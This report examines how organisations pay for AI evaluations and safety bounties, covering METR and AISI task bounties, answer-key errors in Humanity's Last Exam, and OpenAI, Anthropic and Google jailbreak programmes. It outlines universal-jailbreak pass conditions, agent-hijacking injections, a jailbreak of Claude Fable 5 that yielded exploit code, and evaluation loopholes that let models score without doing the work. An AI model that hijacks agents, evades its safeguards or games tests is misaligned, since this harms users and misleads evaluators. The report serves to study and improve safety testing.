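| Time to build | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Payment at METR's basic rate | $6,000 | $600 |
| METR's payment per hour of building | $600 | $15 |
| Payment at AISI's hourly rate | £1,000 to £2,000 | £4,000 to £8,000 |

Under METR's formula, nobody who needed the money would build task B, since even the maximum bonus would raise the payment to only $900. Task A would still pay well if the author shared the $6,000 with a tester who spent the full 20 hours on it, since they would earn $200 an hour for 30 hours of combined work.

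This mostly suited METR, which was looking for long tasks and preferred ones that could run on a single virtual machine. Its guidance suggests replacing a task in which the agent monitors a large company network for an attack with one in which it studies the network's logs afterwards. The second task is cheaper to build and run, but it tests something different, because a model that can reconstruct a past attack might be no good at stopping one in progress. METR said it would waive its practical requirements for especially good tasks, but its basic rate didn't cover the extra work.

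METR's formula also gives authors a reason to make tasks longer than necessary. Task A's author could plant ten similar faults instead of one and claim several times the hours, even though the extra repairs would show little more about the model. METR's reduced rate for repeated steps addresses this. Exaggerated times are harder to catch because the main evidence is the log of a tester who shares the bounty.

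The HCAST contributor was uneasy because they had to recruit and manage the tester, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor wrote that they had been honest but that others might not be. METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version, so at least one figure is very likely wrong.

METR could check a reported time by having its own people attempt the task, but this is expensive. A co-author of the 2025 study, replying to the contributor, said that METR had already spent over $150,000, on top of the cost of the bounty, on having people complete tasks to establish how long they take. METR's exception for very long tasks makes the problem worse. A 40-hour task would be worth $12,000 but could qualify for an expedited run, which might leave METR with only the tester's estimate of its length. The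 tasks with the largest payments could therefore have the weakest evidence for their length. METR can pay less for untested parts, which limits the gain from exaggerating, but an honest author whose task really is too long to test could also be paid less.

Any exaggeration seems to have done little damage to METR's early results. The contributor repeated the main analysis of the 2025 study without the tasks whose times were only estimates, and the trend barely changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well. Models may also have failed nearly all of these tasks anyway, so it hardly mattered whether METR listed a task as 10 hours or 20. The contributor also pointed out that this second explanation would no longer hold once models start to complete such tasks.

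AISI's formula makes both tasks worth building, but it doesn't reward efficiency. A builder who finds a way to finish task B in 20 hours could halve their own payment. Exaggerated hours are a risk here too, because builders can work unobserved. AISI's main protection was to approve the design first. A reviewer who has seen the plan can judge roughly how long the work should take before anyone claims payment. AISI also gave feedback during construction and could reject a task that fell short of its criteria. These checks take up technical staff's time, some of it on designs that never become tests.

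Paying by the hour for building a task also doesn't directly reflect how hard the task is for a model. A task that every current model can solve can take as many hours to build as one that none can. AISI had to rely on its judging criteria to distinguish such tasks, while METR's formula included a measure of difficulty in the price.

### Paying for questions that models fail

An organiser could instead pay only for tests that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, worked roughly like this. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI invited experts to write the questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers first put each submission to several leading models, and only questions that the models got wrong went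 on to human reviewers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

The exam tests academic knowledge, not dangerous capabilities, but the same filter could cause problems in any evaluation. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, in which case even a correct answer is marked wrong. The filter therefore removes most easy questions with correct keys but keeps nearly all questions with incorrect keys.

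Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 30 of them (3%) have wrong answer keys. If the models solve 90% of the 970 sound questions, 97 of these remain after filtering. All 30 faulty questions remain too, assuming no model makes the same mistake as the question's author. About 24% of the 127 remaining questions then have wrong keys, up from 3% of those submitted.

The share of surviving answer keys that are wrong grows as models improve. It would be about 6% if models could solve only half of the sound questions, and about three-quarters if they could solve 99%. This can happen even when every expert is honest, because a question with a mistaken answer key gets through the filter more easily than a good question that isn't quite hard enough.

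Audits of Humanity's Last Exam found many disputed answers. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers then ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported disagreement with about 18% of the answers. Neither audit measured how much of the problem came from the filter. That would require auditing a sample of the questions the filter rejected.

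A broken agent task can mislead evaluators in the same way. If a necessary file is missing, every model scores zero and the task looks extremely hard. METR's best protection was to have a person complete the task, which proves it is possible. The expedited run removes much of this protection for the longest tasks, which models are also most likely to fail even when nothing is broken.

Checks before publication don't catch every fault. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks it had used in an earlier published study and updated another 53, so the revision affected two-fifths of the set (METR, 2026). For 13 of the updated tasks, only the human time estimate changed. The other changes were generally to tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Confusing descriptions can hide an ability that a model has, and loopholes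 make it look more capable than it is.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's revised suite contained 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of these and relied on estimates for the other 26. The earlier suite had 14 tasks of this length, six with measured times.

The new tasks were still useful. METR uses its suite to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the plausible range went from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times with the revised suite. The range was still wide, from just under three hours to just over 12, because the suite had so few long tasks.

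All 73 added tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original study and added them after they passed its quality checks. At least part of the shortage, then, came from a lack of checking, because these tasks had already been written. A larger bounty for new submissions wouldn't have fixed that unless it also paid for more checking.

The need to keep tasks secret adds to the demand for new ones. Apart from a set of very short tasks, only 32 of the 170 in METR's 2025 study had stayed fully private. For the others, the problem or even the solution was online, and later models may have trained on it. The HCAST contributor tried to repeat the analysis with only the private tasks, but the study's researchers replied that there were too few to give a useful answer. One of them calculated that the uncertainty in the trend would be about seven times as large. He wished he had 170 good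 private tasks, but there hadn't been time to build them. Even the "fully private" label depends on trust, since METR would struggle to find out if a contributor had used the same idea elsewhere.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes the revised suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could already do most of what it tested. In April, METR announced a set of much longer coding tasks that it had funded and developed with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reports evidence that AI can now do some coding tasks that take weeks.

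The old bounty would be hard to apply to tasks of this length. A task that takes two working weeks, or 80 hours, would cost $24,000 at METR's former rate. A full trial would occupy a skilled tester for the whole two weeks, and if the tester found a serious fault near the end, somebody might have to start again. The alternative is to estimate how long a task takes, as METR had already done for most of its tasks of eight hours or more.

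METR has since extended its suite again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents results on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgement. These help to fill a gap, but they can be expensive to score because a person has to read work such as a research proposal and decide whether it is any good, rather than having a computer check whether a program passes its tests.

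In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR would have little reason to buy designs from the public if AI could already produce good ones, but on this evidence it can't. Models may still save human authors time by writing code or looking for faults.

### Grants for evaluations

Grants are another way to pay for new tests, and they suit larger projects. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for tests of AI agents in November 2023. In early 2025 it issued a second call, now closed, for work on capability evaluations. It asked applicants for a short expression of interest, aimed to reply within two weeks and said it was ready to provide substantial funding for ambitious, well-designed proposals. The grants were meant for a particular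 team's planned project, whereas METR's bounty paid for finished tasks from anyone who could build them.

The second call asked for harder tasks than METR's bounty did. Coefficient Giving wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many evaluations can only help rule a risk out. If a model fails an easy hacking test, it is probably not a dangerous hacker, but passing doesn't prove that it is one.

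The two organisations also disagreed about how closely a test should match a particular danger. Coefficient Giving preferred testing specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, over testing general skills like coding. METR mostly wanted natural tasks that exercised general abilities, including dull work such as fixing a broken software set-up or cleaning data. It argued that if an agent can complete many kinds of expert projects lasting several days, ruling out a few specific disaster scenarios won't show that it is safe.

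METR's argument is strong for judging whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, because nobody can list every way to cause harm. Coefficient Giving's approach is better for showing that a danger is real. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would learn more from a completed attack on a realistic network than from a high score in general programming. Such a network is slow to build, like task B in the example above, and METR's formula would have paid little for it.

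Coefficient Giving also encouraged applicants to compare models with people where relevant, often with both professionals and novices. Comparisons with novices are useful because a model that falls short of an expert could still help a beginner do something they couldn't otherwise do. A team with a grant can budget for these trials before it starts, whereas under METR's bounty, the author had to find a tester willing to work for a share of a reward that METR might not pay.

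The evidence that the grants produced usable tests is stronger than the evidence for either bounty. The 2023 call funded several tests that governments later ran on new models before release. The British and American AI safety institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with LAB-Bench, which covers skills needed in biology research, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. This doesn't prove that grants work better than bounties, because METR kept many of its tasks private and AISI hasn't said what its bounty produced.

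By the second call, Coefficient Giving already considered some existing tests saturated or close to it. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench categories. Cybench had a different limitation. It measured a step towards catastrophic hacking ability but didn't directly test whether a model could discover the most valuable unknown security flaws.

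## Company rewards for defeating safeguards

A developer can still release a model with a dangerous ability behind safeguards, but the danger depends on how well those safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to try to break them. Both companies focus on biology and are looking for a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI at first thought bounties were the wrong tool for problems with a model's behaviour. In 2023 it offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but asked people to report behaviour problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its reason, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws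 in a chatbot's output. This slightly understated Anthropic's efforts, since the company had already been rewarding invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models. Its announcement that month extended the rewards to universal jailbreaks.

### How a hunter wins

The company writes a set of questions that its model must not answer, such as questions about making a biological weapon. A hunter has to find one method that gets the model to answer all of them. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the method had to work from a clean chat, so earlier conversation couldn't prepare the model. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the method not trigger moderation, the company's separate checks for forbidden content. Companies protect their models in layers, and a filter can still catch an exchange after the model cooperates, so a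 hunter has to get past both to defeat the product's safeguards.

The company then has to grade the answers, because a model that has stopped refusing may still be vague or wrong. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for detail and accuracy. If the grading is sound, a full pass shows that the safeguards failed and that the model could answer the questions correctly. It doesn't show how much those answers would help an attacker, who might get the same information from a textbook or a weaker model.

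Requiring a good answer to every question makes the prize harder to win than it may look. If a method gets a good answer to any one question 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it would clear ten questions in a single pass about 11% of the time and five questions about 33% of the time. Real results are not independent, since a method that gets past a filter once will often get past it again on a similar topic. OpenAI's published rules also set no limit on attempts, and in 20 tries at the ten questions, the same method would have about a 90% chance of at least one full pass.

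### OpenAI's biology programme

OpenAI opened its first round in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, an already released version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for its user. The company set ten questions on biology and chemistry and offered $25,000 to the first participant who got the agent to answer them all with one prompt. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

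OpenAI invited testers from a vetted list and took applications from people with experience in security, chemical and biological risk, or attacking AI systems. Applicants described their track record and wrote a 150-word plan. Those it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. The GPT-5 round in September kept the ten questions, the prizes and the non-disclosure requirement.

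In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge from ten questions to five, all on biology. The main prize stayed at $25,000, but OpenAI no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. It also restricted the round to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an application for its coding agent, so a method that worked only in ChatGPT would not have counted. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives the testing period as 28 April to 27 July. The shorter challenge may not have been easier, because OpenAI may have chosen harder questions and its safeguards had probably changed since the previous round.

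OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme on 9 July. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, and said that only GPT-5.6 would count after 27 July. The April terms had promised the GPT-5.5 prize to the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had won that prize, but it seems likely that nobody had, since the company was still offering it in July.

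OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced whether its biology programme now covers GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Outsiders might not hear of such a change, because OpenAI promised notice of scope changes only to participating researchers, who have signed non-disclosure agreements. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cyberattack ability, but the biology programme would pay nothing for a method that unlocked that ability.

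### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's first two rounds tested unreleased safeguards, so its engineers could repair them before customers or attackers encountered them. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards in August 2024 of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, such as cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

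The next round, in May 2025, no longer covered cyberattacks and raised the maximum reward to $25,000. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic invited bounty hunters to attack a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These filters work from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic was preparing them for the stricter protections its policy would require for some more capable future models. The round ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to another programme, which tested the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4.

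Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now accepts submissions at any time. It offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with the same classifiers that protect the public version. Anthropic also wants to see whether its monitoring detects the weaknesses, so an attack could be informative even if it earns no reward.

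Bounty hunters are less certain of their pay from Anthropic than from OpenAI, which offers a fixed sum. Anthropic pays up to a maximum on a sliding scale and decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information. But it offers the reward for each new method, whereas OpenAI's rounds in 2025 and April 2026 promised the main prize only to whoever succeeded first.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme may say that it exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

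In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced another channel on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit methods that get past the cyberattack safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic did not announce a reward.

| Programme | Model | Target | Pass condition | Reward | Entry and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Not named | Unreleased safeguards against weapons and cyberattack help | A set number of harmful questions | Up to $15,000 | By invitation, with applications; no disclosure terms announced |
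| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unreleased classifiers against weapons help | A verified universal jailbreak | Up to $25,000 | By invitation, with applications; no disclosure terms announced |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Ten questions, one prompt, clean chat | $25,000, or $10,000 for several prompts | Vetted; non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry safeguards | As for ChatGPT agent, without triggering moderation | $25,000, or $10,000 for several prompts | Vetted; non-disclosure agreement |
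| Anthropic, continuing (March 2026 terms) | Latest model | Biology classifiers in public use | Detailed answers across a biological question set | Up to $35,000 | By application; non-disclosure agreement, but hunters may say they take part |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Biology safeguards | Five questions, one prompt, clean chat, no moderation | $25,000 | Vetted; non-disclosure agreement |
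| OpenAI, continuing from July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Biology safeguards | A universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biology challenge | $50,000 | By application; non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattack safeguards | None announced; Anthropic reviews each report | None announced | Security researchers, through HackerOne; no disclosure terms announced |

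### What the public bounties leave out

These programmes are separate from the companies' public bounties, which mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that could cause real harm without meeting the usual definition of a security flaw. It mainly covers planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or take a harmful action. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account suspensions.

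A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This rule helps staff confirm a report without dozens of attempts, but it excludes rarer failures. OpenAI holds its models to a much stricter standard in one of its own jailbreak tests, which covers harmful requests from users rather than hijacked agents. A model passes that test only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

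OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks has changed little since 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that the programme's goal "is to reward for bug fixes", and a report must include clear steps to solve the problem. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm, but these reports must also include a specific remedy. In its private biology programme, however, OpenAI will pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak whether or not the finder knows how to stop it.

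The requirement for a remedy would also be hard to meet for anyone who discovered a dangerous capability, because the capability may have no discrete fix. If the model had never refused, they would have no jailbreak to report either.

Google makes a similar distinction, according to the June 2026 forum post that criticised OpenAI's 50% rule. It pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI product taking a harmful action on its own or leaking a user's private data, and more for flaws in its most important products. It does not pay for getting a model to produce content that breaks Google's policies. The post argues that both companies should make an exception for dangerous information.

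Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty and directs people to report them by email instead. The public bounty's disclosure terms are much looser than the private programme's. In the May 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the security flaws they find, provided they agree the timing with the company first. It also offers a safe harbour.

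Companies have a practical reason to keep jailbreaks out of a public programme. OpenAI's examples of what it won't reward include getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. If it paid for these, its staff could spend most of their time reading them. A public offer limited to a fixed set of dangerous questions would avoid much of this work, but the company would have to publish the questions.

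### Prices and payments

SecurityWeek reported that the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty is $7,500. OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the rates OpenAI announced in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyal researchers can bring the total to $172,000.

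A universal biology jailbreak earns $50,000, which is more than the base payment for most critical security flaws but less than a third of the overall maximum. The Safety Bug Bounty pays at most about 4% of that maximum. These figures don't show how much harm OpenAI expects from each kind of problem, because rewards also reflect how hard the flaws are to find and what a skilled person could earn elsewhere, and because few hunters will ever receive the maximum.

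Actual payments from the Safety Bug Bounty seem to have been very small. According to the June 2026 forum post, the programme had paid six rewards since it began, and the average over the latest three months was $250. That was also the minimum reward, so every payment in those months must have been $250. The post dates the start of the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly only in March 2026, so it is unclear whether the six rewards should be judged against eleven months or three.

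The post's author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Too few people might have known about the programme, or OpenAI might have been interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepted and rejected, or why. The programme's scope could also be a factor, since it excludes jailbreaks and hijackings that work less than half the time.

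OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded far more findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or nearly 12 a month. But security researchers have had decades to develop their methods, and OpenAI's ordinary software may contain more faults that fit the rules.

### What happened after somebody found a jailbreak

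The companies' programme notices describe the rules in detail but give few results. Anthropic calls its earlier rounds successful without giving the number of jailbreaks or payments. OpenAI's notices for its biology programme do not name winners or describe any fixes.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report released with the model, gives some idea of how such findings could be used. OpenAI retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also runs internal and external attacks and makes repairs afterwards. The card's safety overview doesn't say whether bounty hunters contributed any of the jailbreaks. In its main published tests of jailbreak resistance, OpenAI used prompts written by other AI models and switched off the additional safeguards that protect the public product. Hunters in the biology programme have to defeat the product with those safeguards on,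 so they could find failures that the published scores don't cover.

The fullest public account of a repair comes from a jailbreak unrelated to any bounty. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

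Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic still expected people to find other jailbreaks.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion while its newest models were off the market, but the comparison is sensible. Anthropic had no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak's severity, although researchers in other areas of security already use common scales to rate flaws.

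Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The company can raise the level at its discretion but can't lower it.

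If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the scoring stops at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would presumably also score 0.

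Anthropic designed the scale to guide its response to a jailbreak and hasn't said it will use it to set rewards. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero on how easily attackers could obtain it. If rewards followed the scale, the hunter who found such a technique would earn less than one who reported a technique already circulating online, all else being equal.

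## How the payment rule directs researchers' effort

Researchers choose what to look for before they know what they will find. A large prize may not attract them, because most searches fail, a rival may report the same finding first, and the organiser may reject the report. The payment rules affect both the size of the prize and each of these risks.

### What a search is worth

A hunter can estimate their expected hourly pay by multiplying the reward by three probabilities: that they find a flaw, that nobody has reported it first, and that the organiser accepts it. They then divide the result by the hours of work. The table applies this formula to two invented flaws.

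| | Common flaw | Rare, severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a finding | 50% | 2% |
| Reward | $250 | $25,000 |
| Chance that nobody reported it first | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of acceptance | 80% | 70% |
| Expected pay for the search | $40 | $315 |
| Hours of work | 2 | 80 |
| Expected pay per hour | $20 | About $4 |

The severe flaw carries a reward 100 times larger, but a hunter who only wants money should look for the common one because its hourly value is higher. Doubling the reward for the severe flaw would raise its hourly value to about $8. The organiser would have to offer about $127,000 to match the hourly value of the common flaw.

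The organiser could also make the search quicker. If a ready-made scaffold and test network cut the work from 80 hours to 16, the original $25,000 prize would be worth about $20 an hour. Clearer judging would help less in this example, because even guaranteed acceptance would raise the pay to only $5 to $6 an hour.

A bigger prize may also attract more rivals. If doubling the prize cuts a bounty hunter's chance of being first from 90% to 60%, the hunter can expect about $5 an hour, rather than the $8 the doubled prize would bring if the chance stayed at 90%.

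The formula leaves out the hunter's attitude to risk. Suppose one hunter spends 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, on common flaws, and another spends the same time looking for severe ones that pay $127,000 each. Both would earn about $40,000 on average, assuming the supply of common flaws lasts. But the first hunter collects around 160 small payments, while the second has time for 25 searches and faces a 73% chance of earning nothing all year. Few people who depend on the income would accept those odds without a much larger prize.

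The formula also omits factors that make a difficult search more attractive. A hunter may be curious, want to build a reputation or hope for a job. They may also find smaller flaws along the way, or give up after ten hours if the search looks hopeless. But for AI models, the hunter might have to pay for thousands of runs, which would lower the return.

### Paying only the first finder

When only the first report earns money, researchers have a reason to work fast, look where few others are looking, and keep partial progress to themselves. If one researcher has a good scaffold and another has the right prompts, together they might show a dangerous capability that neither could show alone. But unless they agree to share the prize, each risks helping a rival by talking about their work.

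Once someone had claimed the main prize in one of OpenAI's 2025 biology rounds, other researchers would have had little financial reason to look for a second jailbreak, although an attacker could use one that the company had not yet blocked. Anthropic rewards each new jailbreak, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking after the first is found.

Inviting more people to search can make each of them less likely to take part. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which each person knows what a search would cost them and decides whether to take part. If several people find what they are looking for, one of them receives the prize at random. The more people search, the smaller each person's chance of winning, so those with high costs drop out.

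In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, and inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance that anyone finds the object from 31% to 29%. They show that this small loss disappears under fairly general conditions when the object is hard enough to find, so it is probably not a serious problem for the top tiers of an evals-based bounty.

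Even if many people are invited, few may search. In another example, even the most able person must spend a quarter of the prize's value to search, and each searcher has a 50% chance of success. If the organiser invites 2,000 people, only about three search, and the chance of a find is just under 80%. If the lowest search costs are instead close to zero, inviting 100 people raises the chance above 99%. A few people who enjoy the work enough to do it for almost nothing could therefore improve the chance of a find more than inviting many others would.

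Gersbach and colleagues also find that a single prize gives a better chance of success than several smaller ones, though it may not give the sponsor the best return once the prize is paid. But their model assumes that everyone searches for the same object, so it leaves out the problem in the invented example above, where a bounty hunter can look for something easier.

An organiser could instead start with a small prize and raise it until someone reports a finding. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, describe a proposal of this kind by Ozment. A researcher who waits can earn more but risks losing the prize to a rival, so competition limits how long researchers wait.

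When OpenAI doubled the reward in its biology programme to $50,000 in July 2026, anyone who had found a working method in June would have gained $25,000 by waiting to report it. Participants had no obvious way of knowing the increase was coming. If they learn to expect such increases, some may hold back a method while the company's safeguard remains broken.

### Paying for each report

A researcher paid per report has a reason to split one discovery into several reports. If one method makes a model misbehave on five topics and the organiser pays $250 per report, filing a separate report for each topic would earn $1,250 instead of $250.

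Google tries to count underlying flaws instead. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google staff send the problems in each report to the relevant product teams and link duplicates that have the same cause. One report can reveal several flaws, though most reveal none. Counting flaws is harder with an AI model, because staff often can't trace two failures to the same piece of code. They may have to decide whether two prompts use the same trick.

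Paying per report can also lead hunters to ignore patterns. Someone with one striking example can collect the money and move on, even if the developer would learn more from 20 examples that show when the failure occurs. To encourage this slower work, one researcher suggested that entrants to OpenAI's feedback contest submit several examples of the same fault.

The problem gets worse when reports take little effort to produce. Computer Weekly quotes Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a cybersecurity industry group, as saying that bounties traditionally compensated hunters for their effort and skill. AI tools make that less true. Suppose a hunter uses one to produce 12 reports an hour, and the organiser pays $250 for one in every hundred. The hunter earns an average of $30 an hour, more than an honest search for the common flaw would bring in, while the organiser has to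 read 99 bad reports for every good one.

Even good reports can arrive faster than an organiser can use them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund, had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 when it paused new submissions in 2026. It had paid 80% of that money to people who found flaws and 20% to support fixing them. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, AI had made flaws easier to find, and the programme needed a different balance between finding and fixing. If a reward was set when a finding took 80 hours, it may attract far more reports than the organiser can use once a finding takes two hours.

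### Paying more for severe findings

Severity tiers give hunters a reason to take on harder work if the difference in pay is large enough. Google tested this in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its lowest tier unchanged.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 flaws from 487 researchers. Google received about six Tier 0 flaws in the earlier period, or one every three months, and 20 in the later period.

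The elasticity of the response is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in average pay. For all flaws it was 0.21, so doubling the pay would bring in roughly 20% more flaws. For Tier 0 flaws it was 7.2, though the plausible range was wide, from about 2 to 32, because the counts were so small.

Much of the response seems to have come from researchers changing their targets. Those already in Google's programme found fewer flaws overall but more in Tier 0. The number of newcomers hardly changed, though several were unusually productive.

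Google's tiers mainly describe where a flaw is, and its staff rate the severity of the attack separately. The share of flaws they rated high or critical did not rise significantly, so these researchers did not necessarily find worse flaws. An AI bounty that paid most for findings about biology might likewise attract more people to biology without revealing the model's most dangerous capabilities there.

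Some of the Tier 0 increase could also come from staff sorting flaws differently, because Google redrew the columns of its reward table at the same time. The old top column covered applications that permit someone to take over a Google account, and the new one covers Tier 0 domains and flaws with global impact. In October 2024, Google gave its cloud products a separate programme. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the Tier 0 increase remained.

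Tiers can also encourage a hunter to delay a claim. In the invented network bounty described earlier, reaching the seventh milestone earns $20,000 and completing the whole attack earns $200,000. A hunter who reaches the seventh milestone may worry that claiming the prize will alert rivals to their method. Even if waiting forfeits the $20,000, it pays more on average when the hunter has more than a 10% chance of completing the attack first. The evaluator could reduce this problem by paying the $20,000 at once, keeping the method private and letting the same hunter claim the remaining $180,000 later.

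The lower tiers are also useful because they offer a prize that hunters have a realistic chance of winning. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests planting a flaw in the software and paying whoever finds it. Hunters know that this flaw exists, even if they can't be sure that there are real ones. In theory, one planted flaw is enough to persuade more people to search, and some of them also find real flaws. This helps most when the organiser has a small budget, places a high value on finding real flaws and thinks that they probably exist.

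The theory assumes that a single search could uncover either a planted flaw or a real one. If hunters can tell how to find the planted flaw, they may collect that prize and stop searching. An evaluator would face the same risk if it set a low tier that it already knew a model could reach. To avoid it, the low tier would need to require work that also helps with the higher tiers, such as building a scaffold that can explore the network.

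### Ranking the entries

A contest pays for the best entries, however good or bad they are. This limits the organiser's costs, which helps when nobody can set a threshold for payment in advance. Twitter used a contest to look for kinds of bias it had not thought to list.

In a contest, researchers may look for findings that will impress the judges. They might prefer a dramatic example to a dull but more common failure, and hold their work until the deadline so that rivals can't improve on it. Someone with five good findings also has little reason to submit the weaker four if only one can win. If ten people each reveal a serious capability and there are three prizes, seven of them receive nothing, which may discourage them from entering again.

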